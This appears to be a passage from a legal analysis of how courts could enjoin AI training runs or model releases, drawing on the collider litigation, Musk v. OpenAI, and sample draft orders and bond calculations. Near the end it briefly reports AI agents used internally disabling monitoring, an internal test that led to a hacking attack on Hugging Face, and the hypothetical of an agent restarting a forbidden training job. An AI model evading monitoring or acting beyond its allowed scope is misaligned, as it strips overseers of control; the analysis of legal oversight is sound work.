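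| Whether the assessors had a stake in the answer | A CERN employee and a scientist with a pending visiting post there wrote the main paper | Employees who assess the model their company wants to sell |

He thinks serious doubts on any one of these lines could justify an injunction. His best evidence comes from the Long Island collider. One group of physicists put the chance of a particular disaster, under one set of assumptions, below 1 in 5,000. They called this "a comfortable margin of error", though outsiders would probably have disagreed. Three of the group's four members planned to do experiments there. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticised their reasoning, they revised the figure to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their opinion about what was acceptable.

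Johnson thought the odds of disaster at the European collider were very slight, and he called it an open question whether a judge should have stopped the project. He repeated his general idea in *Uncertain Risks* (2022), which describes courts looking at conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and untested assumptions. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he complained that American law lets government agencies decide whether their own experiments are safe enough.

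### Objections to judging the scientists

Physicists disliked the proposal. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, told Cartlidge that a court can't avoid deciding whether the science is right. He had a strong scientific argument, which is that cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Someone who studied only the physicists' conflicts of interest would miss this argument. Don Lincoln, of the American laboratory Fermilab, worried that a trial would give weight to arguments that the science doesn't support and reward a "silver tongue". The collider has since run for years without incident, as its defenders predicted, though Johnson would say that this doesn't prove the original assurances were sound.

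AI developers can't make an equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because nothing like their models has already occurred in nature. A judge who looked past the conflicts of interest at an AI company would therefore find less scientific reassurance than at CERN, so evidence of those conflicts deserves more weight. But the plaintiff still has to show that the model is dangerous, and that evidence can't do so, because a biased tester may have reached the right answer.

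The proposal may also be too broad. All the leading developers test their own models, face commercial pressure to release them and use methods that are still new. If those facts raise serious questions about one release, they raise them about every release, and the judge cannot use them to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. She would have to look for something unusual about the release in question, such as a test the staff dropped to meet a deadline or a warning that somebody deleted.

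Johnson's approach also has legal problems. His test requires only serious questions and hardships that tip sharply towards the plaintiff. It omits the separate showing of likely harm that the Supreme Court required in *Winter* a year before his article, so a federal judge couldn't issue an injunction on his test alone. The test would fit better in a California state court. Johnson also relies on documents and sworn questioning to expose groupthink, and a plaintiff with 27 days before a release may get neither in time.

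Some of his sympathisers want the inquiry held outside court. Kent told Cartlidge that independent experts should assess such an experiment before anyone builds it, and that it should go ahead only if the risk is below an agreed limit. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis on the collider dispute, would still examine the people and the quality of their work, but separately from any estimate of probability. The aim would be to judge whether a safety assessment is as reliable as it should be.

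Arvidsson's version suits an AI case better than Johnson's. A judge who finds that a developer's own staff rushed the tests, or that nobody outside the company checked them, has a much better basis for ordering a proper assessment before release than for declaring the model too dangerous. That order would also cost the developer less than one blocking release if the model turned out to be safe. In federal court, though, the plaintiff would still have to show likely harm to get even an order for an assessment.

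## Musk v. OpenAI: one attempt from motion to verdict

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI appears to be the only attempt to restrain a leading AI developer that has gone from a motion for a preliminary injunction to a verdict. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. On 29 November 2024 he asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, and in May 2026 she dismissed his main claims because he had sued too late. Although Musk never asked her to stop a training run or a release, she ruled on who may sue and how much proof they need at an early stage, and anyone trying to stop a run would face the same questions.

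The judge took 95 days to decide the motion, more than three times the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. Musk had asked for a hearing on 7 January, but it took place on 4 February, and the judge issued her 16-page order 28 days later. Between the motion and the order, OpenAI released at least two new models, o3-mini and GPT-4.5.

Musk had also been slow, asking for the injunction 116 days after he sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. OpenAI criticized him for the delay and called the motion an "evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. The judge didn't rely on the delay in her order. At the hearing, she warned both sides that such motions rarely succeed. Courthouse News' *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025) reports that she had last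 granted one in 2020, in Epic's dispute with Apple.

### Four requests, none about safety

Musk sued alongside his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former member of the OpenAI nonprofit. They brought 26 claims against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, Microsoft and others. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) made four requests based on a few of those claims.

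| Request | Legal basis | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against investing in OpenAI's competitors | Federal antitrust law (Sherman Act, section 1) | Almost no evidence beyond news articles |
| No overlap between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and no use of information gained that way | Federal antitrust law (Clayton Act, section 8) | Both people concerned had left before the plaintiffs made the claim |
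| No conversion of the nonprofit into a for-profit, and no transfer of its important assets | Breach of charitable trust | A "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust |
| No business between OpenAI and any company in which a defendant has a material financial interest | California's rules on self-dealing in charities (section 5233) | Neither Musk nor Zilis was still a member |

The motion mentioned dangerous products, and Clough (2024), in *Musk Asks Court To Halt OpenAI's Conversion To For-Profit*, reports that it described harm to members of the public as competitors, donors and taxpayers, and "simply as people" worried about unsafe AI. But OpenAI could have obeyed all four requested orders and kept training and releasing models under the nonprofit's control, without delaying any of them.

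The requests were also very broad. Each would have barred "any action" that tended to have a forbidden effect, and the judge criticised Musk's filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

### Newspaper articles in place of witnesses

The first request concerned a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had no standing to bring the claim because any injury was xAI's. xAI relied on three articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. News articles are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. Federal judges may consider hearsay on a motion for a preliminary injunction, but Gonzalez Rogers gave these articles little weight. xAI had admitted that it couldn't produce a sworn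 statement from any investor to confirm its theory. It attached further statements to its final brief, but she disregarded them because OpenAI had had no chance to respond.

OpenAI hadn't filed much evidence either. When Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked at the hearing why Altman hadn't filed a sworn denial, the judge said, "That's fair. Where is it?" Altman then swore that he had never made investors promise not to invest in competitors. He said OpenAI had only told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose it if they made active investments in a rival. The judge found no evidence from investors to rebut this. She also saw no irreparable harm, because xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

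This part of the ruling should worry anyone planning to sue over a training run, because most of what outsiders know about disagreements inside AI companies comes from the press, including the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. A plaintiff who files only such reports will probably lose to one sworn statement from the company. The rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, so system cards and the incident notices that OpenAI sent to outside organisations are much better evidence. A sworn statement from one engineer would be better still. The plaintiff has to file all of this with the motion, since the court may not consider anything saved for the reply.

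xAI also argued that the harm was irreparable because early leaders in AI are so hard to catch. Its only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a two-year lead, and the judge thought that was far too little. A developer resisting a pause would argue something very similar, namely that it could never recover the lost months. The plaintiff can cite this ruling and ask for proof.

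### Directors who had already left

Federal antitrust law bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Law360 reports that federal agencies backed the plaintiffs' concerns about the overlap. But the plaintiffs added a claim under this law only in November 2024, four months after Templeton left.

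The plaintiffs cited *W. T. Grant*, the Supreme Court decision that keeps defendants from ending a case simply by stopping the challenged conduct. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that the rule applies only to suits that were valid when filed, and that here "there was no claim to moot." If a plaintiff sues while the conduct is going on, the defendant has to show that it won't happen again. But a plaintiff who sues after it has stopped has to show that a new injury is "certainly impending", and interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving the board didn't show that.

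In federal court, it could matter a great deal whether someone sues over a training run before or after the developer pauses. Someone who had sued the day before OpenAI stopped training in September 2026 could have made the company prove that the danger was over. Someone who sued three days into the pause would have had to prove that training was about to resume and would cause harm. OpenAI's announcement that it meant to resume would have helped with the first point but not the second. The rule comes from the Constitution's limits on federal courts, so it doesn't bind state judges, though many would ask similar questions.

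### Members who had left too

The fourth request accused Altman of self-dealing. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code lets a court undo certain deals between a charity and its own directors, but only at the request of the attorney general, the charity itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or someone the attorney general has made a relator. Musk had been a member until February 2018 and Zilis until March 2023, but the judge held that past membership isn't enough. Musk and Zilis had asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to make them relators, and he hadn't replied. A month later he declined to join the case, as *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

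She dismissed this claim and the one about the boards altogether. In arguing that they could sue, Musk and Zilis had cited *Turner v. Victoria*, in which a director who lost her seat after suing could continue the case. But they had left before they sued. People who object to what a board is doing tend to resign first and go public afterwards. An OpenAI Foundation director who resigned over a dangerous run before suing would probably lose the right to sue.

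### The emails behind the $44 million

Only the third request, to stop the conversion, came close to succeeding. Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million by the judge's count, though some later reports put the figure at $38 million. He said he gave it on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. If so, the gifts formed a charitable trust and the conversion would breach it.

No gift agreement existed, so Musk relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. In September 2017, when his co-founders were considering a for-profit structure, he told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit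 structure!"

Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of any such commitment. California judges also prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift. But other emails suggested that Musk himself had thought about turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and the question of who would win "a toss-up", which wasn't enough for a preliminary injunction.

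### What the judge gave Musk

The rest of her analysis was much more favorable to Musk. OpenAI argued that he lacked standing because he had had no direct connection with it for years. The law is moving from the view that a donor can't sue to enforce a charitable trust toward the view, followed in some California decisions, that a donor can. She applied the newer view for this motion and denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim for lack of standing.

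She also thought that if there was a trust, the balance of hardships "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so it wouldn't be unfair to make the company keep its structure for a while if the case moved quickly. To identify the public interest, she used the nonprofit's certificates of incorporation, which describe a charity that isn't for anyone's private gain. She wrote that the public would benefit from an injunction if a transfer to a for-profit put that purpose at risk.

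At the hearing, the judge seemed doubtful about irreparable harm and called Musk's argument a stretch in a case of "billionaires versus billionaires". In the order, she accepted a different harm, one to the public. She agreed that a nonprofit causes significant and irreparable harm when it uses the public's money, by which she meant donations for which donors had received tax deductions, to turn itself into a for-profit. This is a slightly odd example, because a company can pay back money. The better reason to call the harm irreparable may be that a conversion is so hard to unwind. Either way, a state can complain of this harm more naturally than the owner of a competing company can.

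Musk's own conduct made that problem worse. Six days after the hearing, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which made his argument that nobody should own them less convincing. The judge said she didn't need to consider the offer, but added that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Musk may have come closer to an injunction than the result suggests. A toss-up on the merits would normally raise the serious questions that the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale requires. But the judge treated the other three factors as dependent on whether a trust existed, so the same doubt weakened his case on every factor. Posner's formula, described earlier, counts that doubt only once. With a 50% chance of winning, the result would depend only on which side would lose more from a wrong decision.

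The judge never assessed how much an injunction would harm OpenAI. OpenAI had argued that the "sweeping relief" Musk wanted would cripple its business, and investors who had put in $6.6 billion could ask for their money back if the company hadn't completed its for-profit conversion by October 2026. But that deadline was about a year after the trial she was offering, so OpenAI might have been able to withstand an injunction that lasted only until the trial.

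Instead of an injunction, the judge offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on OpenAI's conversion and perhaps the related contract claims, with everything else on hold. She didn't expect the whole case to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028.

### Did the order invite someone else to sue?

Most headlines reported a defeat for Musk, but the journalist Garrison Lovely disagreed. He thought the main obstacle was Musk's doubtful standing, and that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the core claim could succeed if the right person brought it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly had standing, so the order put pressure on them to act. Michael Dorff, whom Lovely had interviewed about the nonprofit's purpose, called the order "a big win for Musk" because the claim was going to trial. A former OpenAI employee told Lovely that if Musk had standing, his chance of winning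 was well over 75%.

The reply to Lovely is that the judge had already accepted Musk's standing, at least for this motion, but couldn't decide whether the emails had created a trust, which was a question of fact. Her favourable remarks about the public interest and the hardships all begin with some version of "if a trust was created". On this view, she discussed those factors because judges have to go through each one, not to send anyone a signal. She also didn't find that the conversion would be wrong in itself, apart from any promise to Musk.

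Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, read the order to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the court needed more evidence (NBC Bay Area, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit*, 2025).

The reply seems to me to read the text correctly, and the former employee's odds look far too high given the word "toss-up". But Lovely's practical conclusion may still hold for another reason. An attorney general doesn't need Musk's emails, because California law treats a charity's assets as a charitable trust whatever any donor wrote. The judge also looked to the certificates of incorporation to find the charity's purpose. The question on which Musk's motion failed would hardly have come up for Bonta, but he would still have had to prove that the conversion departed from that purpose, which the judge didn't decide.

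The attorneys general acted by negotiating rather than suing. The order can't have started that process, because Jennings had opened Delaware's review almost five months earlier. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the plan, according to Delaware News (2025).

### Briefs from Delaware and Encode

In December 2024 the court received two amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people or groups who aren't parties to a case. In one, Delaware Attorney General Jennings told the court about her review of OpenAI's plan, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports. She took no position on the injunction, but said that she was well placed to judge what served the charity's beneficiaries and would seek an injunction herself if necessary. Musk answered that Delaware's interest was welcome but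 late and that the state couldn't protect his interests, according to Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). A brief like hers may make an injunction less likely, because a judge has less reason to step in for a private plaintiff when a public official is already reviewing the plan and can go to court at any time. Nothing in the order shows that her brief had this effect.

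The other brief came from Encode, a youth-led AI safety campaign group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the request to stop the conversion, and it is the only document in this part of the case that focused mainly on safety. Encode argued first that the public has an interest in safe AI. It cited the statement signed by Altman that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a poll in which 86% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

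Encode's legal argument was stronger than its polling. A charity's directors must pursue its mission, which OpenAI had described to the tax authorities as AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh that mission against profit. Encode doubted that a company with investors to repay could keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival that was close to AGI. It also pointed to a 2022 text message in which Altman said that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power that the conversion would end.

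Encode's last argument was that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit shouldn't sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that money might not matter much after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would be built only once. If both were true, no payment could compensate the charity for losing control. This reasoning would fit well in an argument about irreparable harm, but it depends on taking the company's claims literally, which a judge is unlikely to do without evidence.

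Gonzalez Rogers accepted both briefs but cited neither in her order, which didn't discuss safety. She later turned away a brief from former OpenAI employees because she didn't find it helpful. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* suggests that timing may explain the difference, because Encode's brief arrived while she was still considering whether to stop the conversion. Former employees who know something about a dangerous model would do better as witnesses, because an amicus brief is argument and their sworn statements would be evidence.

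### The restructuring came before the trial

OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025, 238 days after the order and six months before the trial began. Unlike the deal Musk had attacked, this one left the nonprofit in control. It also gave Microsoft a 27% stake. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Toberoff said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal".

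The trial was postponed from the autumn of 2025 to 27 April 2026, almost fourteen months after the order. By then Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring rather than prevent it, and to remove Altman and Brockman, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust; other reports put the sum at up to $180 billion.

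A judge can in theory restore a company's earlier corporate structure, though that would be messy once new investors hold shares, but she can't reverse the publication of model weights. Even an expedited trial in a large federal case is much too slow for a training run, which would have finished long before the first witness testified.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Under the verdict form, the jurors had to consider the deadline first and skip the remaining questions on any claim that had missed it. So they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They also didn't reach OpenAI's other defence, that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for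 a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The jury was only advisory, because Musk sought equitable relief, which a judge decides. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims from the bench. Her written order followed on 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed along with the breach claim, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

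International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk filed the complaints in August and November 2024, so these dates imply time limits of three, two and three years. He was too late on any claim where the harm happened before the cut-off date.

Musk's own account weakened his case on timing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he told the court Altman "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit arm that became "the main thing" at OpenAI. But the founders had decided by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm, and Musk left the board the following year. His angry emails from 2017 were his best evidence that a promise existed, but they also showed that he had been suspicious for seven years before he sued. After the verdict, he wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it!", and the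 jury had decided the case on that question.

Someone suing over a dangerous model could make the same mistake by basing the claim on years of neglect, such as safety staff leaving and promises being quietly dropped. A long pattern makes the latest decision look worse, but it also gives the company an early date from which to count the limitations period. A careful plaintiff would sue over a particular run or release and use the history as background.

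In March 2025 the judge treated OpenAI's conversion as something that might still happen and that she could therefore stop. She didn't discuss the deadline for filing the claims. If she had granted the injunction, it would have blocked the conversion for more than a year, and Musk would still have lost because he filed too late.

### The promised appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk promised to appeal, but he hadn't filed a notice of appeal when Mondaq's article appeared, some time after 10 August 2026. This was because the judge had split the case in two, and a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished with all of it. On 19 May Musk asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which a federal rule allows if there is no good reason to wait. She hadn't yet entered one. Some reports of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer concern a different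 case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

If an appeal goes ahead, the advisory jury may complicate it. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would review the judge's findings instead. If Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings on whether OpenAI broke a trust, years after the restructuring.

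The remaining litigation in Oakland is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI are still pursuing antitrust and false-advertising claims, and OpenAI has countersued. In June the judge expressed doubts about the remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, who will help her manage the antitrust claims if the parties don't settle.

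### If Musk had asked her to stop a release

If the motion had included a fifth request, that OpenAI not release its next model until outside experts had tested it, Musk would have had to base that request on the charitable trust. The parts of the order that favoured him would have supported it much less than they seem to.

The first difficulty is the certificates of incorporation, which the judge quoted as saying that OpenAI exists to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology and will seek to open-source it when applicable. The passage doesn't mention safety, and because releasing a model is distribution, OpenAI could have argued that withholding one, rather than releasing it, would depart from its purpose. Musk's 2016 email did call for "caution", but that is a much vaguer condition on a gift than remaining a nonprofit.

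The balance of hardships would also have been different in a suit to block a release. OpenAI's founders had promised not to enrich themselves, so the judge saw nothing unfair in making them wait to change the company's structure. Nobody had promised not to release products, and a blocked release costs money every week. The judge could find irreparable harm in the conversion itself, without predicting what anyone would do afterwards, but to stop a release she would have needed evidence that the particular model was likely to hurt people.

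Musk had no signed document with terms, so the judge couldn't tell whether OpenAI had accepted a binding obligation. Bonta has had one since October 2025, and it lets the Foundation's safety committee halt a release. If he asked a court to enforce it, the judge wouldn't have to work out from old emails whether OpenAI had promised anything. The dispute would be over what the agreement covers, and its wording is much less clear on training runs than on releases.

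## What the order would say, what it would cost and how it would be enforced

A plaintiff seeking an injunction normally gives the judge a draft order. The judge in Musk's case considered his requests too broad, but someone trying to stop a dangerous model can ask for much less than a ban. The scope of the order affects how large a bond the plaintiff must post and whether anyone would notice if the company disobeyed.

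### Six possible orders

The orders in this table run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Order | What the court would have to supervise | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose test results to the board or the state | Whether complete papers arrived | The recipient notices if nothing comes, but gaps surface only through an insider or later documents |
| Give notice before a release | One date | The public sees the release |
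| Hold a board vote on a written safety assessment | Whether the directors received the assessment and voted | The company can't produce minutes |
| Admit an outside monitor | The monitor's access and fees, and quarrels over both | The monitor reports it |
| Delay a release for a fixed time | Almost nothing until the time is up | Customers and journalists see the product |
| Halt a training run | What the company's chips are doing, day and night | Computing logs, cloud bills or an insider |

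A harsh order can be easy to enforce. An order delaying a release might cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone can check online whether the product is out. A disclosure order costs almost nothing, yet a judge may never learn that the company left out the test with the worst results. The court would also have to keep the disclosed documents sealed, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen shouldn't be public.

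Judges usually appoint monitors after a trial or with the company's consent. In 2013 a federal judge who had found that Apple conspired to raise e-book prices appointed a monitor for the company, and Apple fought the monitor over his fees and his requests to interview executives. A monitor at an AI developer would need access to systems while they run, and most of the people qualified to do the job work for developers.

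A judge could also allow a release on conditions, which would be stricter than appointing a monitor but more lenient than ordering a delay. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. An order could require a similar safeguard and let experts test whether it works, but it couldn't sensibly require that the safeguard never fail. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every attempt to get around its safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), so a company under an order that required perfection might be in contempt from the first day.

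### Why judges would rather forbid than command

The mildest orders on the list require the company to act, which creates a problem in Delaware. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *C&J Energy Services, Inc. v. City of Miami* (2014). C&J, an oilfield company, had agreed to merge with a division of its competitor Nabors, and stockholders complained that the board had never looked for a better offer. The trial judge thought a breach of duty "plausible". He postponed the stockholders' vote for 30 days and ordered C&J to seek other bids during that time, though its contract with Nabors forbade that.

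The Supreme Court reversed him on several grounds. A judge can order a company to act only after a trial or on undisputed facts, and this judge had only a written record with many disputed facts. A preliminary injunction traditionally preserves the status quo. If it was a mistake, the judge can lift it and the parties can proceed after some delay, but a company that has already sought other buyers can't undo that.

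A judge may therefore refuse to order even a board meeting before trial, the same difficulty that Strine noted in *Massey*. The draft avoids this by turning the command into a condition. It bars the company from releasing the model until the board has voted on the safety assessment, rather than ordering the board to vote, so the company can obey by doing nothing.

However, judges look at what an injunction would do in practice, not just how it is worded, as the California Supreme Court did in *Daly v. San Bernardino County* (2021). A ban on a release that hasn't happened is fairly safe from being treated as an order to act. "Shall not train without round-the-clock monitoring", served in the middle of a run, is much closer to an order to install the monitoring. The plaintiff could then look for undisputed facts. If the company admits that its directors never saw the test results, a Delaware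 judge could, without a trial, order the company to send the results to them.

*C&J* also protects outsiders. The trial judge had declared that seeking other bids would not breach the contract with Nabors, although nobody had shown that Nabors did anything wrong. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't strip an innocent company of its rights while holding it to the deal. By the same reasoning, a judge who halts a training run can't excuse the developer from paying for the chips it has rented. Customers who were promised early access also keep whatever claims their contracts give them.

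### Why the order must be specific

People can be fined or jailed for disobeying an injunction, so they have to be able to tell what it forbids. The federal rule, which Delaware's closely follows, requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to the complaint or another document. A court therefore can't issue the most obvious order against an AI developer, to follow its own published safety framework. The plaintiff has to copy the relevant steps into the order, which tends to reveal how many depend on vague words such as "sufficient".

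In 1967 the US Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding against a dockworkers' union because the judge had ordered it to comply with an arbitrator's award and nobody could explain what that meant in practice. An order to "test your models safely" would be too vague for the same reason. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A complaint can be that general, but an order would have to define a secure environment.

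### A sample order against a release

This draft is an illustration. It makes a board vote and a 30-day wait conditions of the release:

> 1. Defendant shall not give anyone except its own employees access to the Model until 30 days after it files the statement described in paragraph 4.
> 2. "The Model" means the model that Defendant now calls [internal name], every copy of its weights, and every model made by further training those weights, under any name.
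> 3. "Access" includes use through Defendant's servers, previews for selected customers, and possession of the weights.
> 4. The statement counts only if the chief executive swears to it and attaches the written safety assessment of the Model and the minutes of the meeting at which Defendant's directors voted on it.
> 5. This order binds Defendant, its officers and employees, and anyone who receives a copy of it and acts in concert with them.

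The company couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model, because paragraph 2 applies to the weights, whatever the model is called. It might avoid the order by distillation, which means training a new model, with its own weights, on the old model's answers. The draft could add "or trained mainly on the Model's answers", but developers routinely use one model's output to train the next, and the judge would have to decide what "mainly" means.

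Paragraph 5 covers an affiliate that releases the model for the company. It probably doesn't cover a business partner that received the weights before the order and releases them for its own reasons. California's suit leaves some room to add such a partner as a defendant. Besides the two OpenAI entities, it names 100 "Does", unidentified defendants whom the state can name later, IBTimes UK reports.

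The largest gap in the draft order is that it lets employees run the model, so the company could set thousands of agents to work on its own systems without releasing anything. Internal use can also cause harm outside the company, as when internal testing led to the attack on Hugging Face. The judge could bar the company from connecting the model to the internet. The company would answer that the order requires a proper assessment, and that it can't properly test an agent built to use the internet without a connection.

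The draft also requires an assessment but sets no standard for its quality, so a two-page document would comply. A judge could list the tests that the assessment must cover, but she would then be designing a safety programme on a few weeks' evidence.

Drafting an order too broadly also has drawbacks. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, without permission. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the directive didn't order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, so a developer that runs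 a model on its own servers can obey a stop order within hours.

### A sample order against a training run

> 1. From noon on [date], Defendant shall not perform any computation that changes the weights of the Model, except under paragraph 3.
> 2. "The Model" means the model whose weights Defendant saved at [time and date] as [label], and every model that starts from those weights or from any other saved copy made in the same run.
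> 3. Defendant may use up to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations a week to test and repair the Model's safeguards, in any week for which its head of training has filed a sworn log of that work.
> 4. This order applies wherever the chips used for the computation are and whoever owns them.
> 5. Defendant may ask the Court, on two days' notice, to lift this order once the Model has passed [named containment tests].

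The allowance in paragraph 3 is small. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would use it up in about seven hours. The log is a condition of the allowance, so the order doesn't need a separate command to report, which a Delaware judge might refuse before trial.

The draft forbids any change to the weights, so the company can't evade it by calling the next stage "fine-tuning", but it could start a new run with the same data and methods. To prevent that, the order would have to cover every model trained with more than some amount of compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations above which SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. That would shut down the company's most advanced work based on evidence about a single run, and an appeals court would probably find it too broad.

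The company could also make the existing model more dangerous without more training, by giving it better tools or running many copies together. Only the company has the information needed to fill in the blanks in paragraph 2, so a plaintiff without an inside source would first need the judge to order early disclosure.

Detecting a breach is harder still. The obvious evidence is the company's own computing logs, but OpenAI has reported that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. A cloud provider's records would be more trustworthy, and electricity bills would be even harder to fake. But the bills wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

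The company might breach the order without any person deciding to, if an AI agent doing its research restarted a training job. In federal court that probably wouldn't excuse the company, because civil contempt doesn't depend on intent. No court has dealt with such a case.

### What the bond protects

Before a preliminary injunction takes effect, the plaintiff usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. *Court determines amount of bond for injunction* (2018) quotes Delaware's rule, which allows no preliminary injunction "except upon the giving of security" in an amount the judge thinks proper.

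The amount of the bond also limits what a wrongly enjoined company can recover. The rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Guzzetta v. Service Corporation of Westover Hills* (2010). The Guzzettas had bought the house next door, intending to demolish it. In 2007 the neighbourhood association got an injunction on the ground that their deed forbade the demolition. The deed did not forbid it, and the Guzzettas won the case more than two years later. They had asked for a bond of at least $79,146.94, but the judge had set it at $10,000, so they recovered only $10,000 in damages, in addition to their fees and costs.

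The Supreme Court sent the case back. It said that because the bond is the defendant's only recourse, a judge should "err on the high side" and must explain any figure well below a credible estimate of the losses. In the court's view, setting the bond too high does little harm, because the defendant still has to prove its losses and a bond typically costs a very small fraction of its face value. On remand, the Delaware Court of Chancery raised the bond to $26,353.

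### A 30-day delay at a large developer

Suppose a developer's revenue is running at $70 billion a year and 10% of it depends on the new model. A 30-day delay then puts at stake

$70 billion × (30 ÷ 365) × 10% ≈ $575 million

The developer's actual loss could be much smaller, because it would save some costs during the delay and many customers would buy a month later. If half the revenue would have gone on costs and two-thirds of customers wait, the loss is about $96 million. The loss could also be larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival during the delay, as the developer's expert will argue. After *Guzzetta*, a Delaware judge would have to explain setting a bond far below the expert's figure, unless she found that figure not credible.

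If the bond cost 1% of its face value, the plaintiff would pay $5.75 million, which a large pension fund could afford. But the bond's issuer expects the plaintiff to repay whatever it pays out, and may want collateral. In a derivative suit any recovery goes to the company, so the fund would risk up to $575 million of its pensioners' money even though it would receive nothing directly. A Delaware group called Concerned Citizens posted a bond of $354,858 in 2018 (Delaware Supreme Court, 2021), less than one-thousandth of the amount here.

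The plaintiff would have to pay if the company had a right to do what the judge forbade, even if the model was dangerous. If the directors turn out to have breached no duty, the company had that right and was wrongly enjoined.

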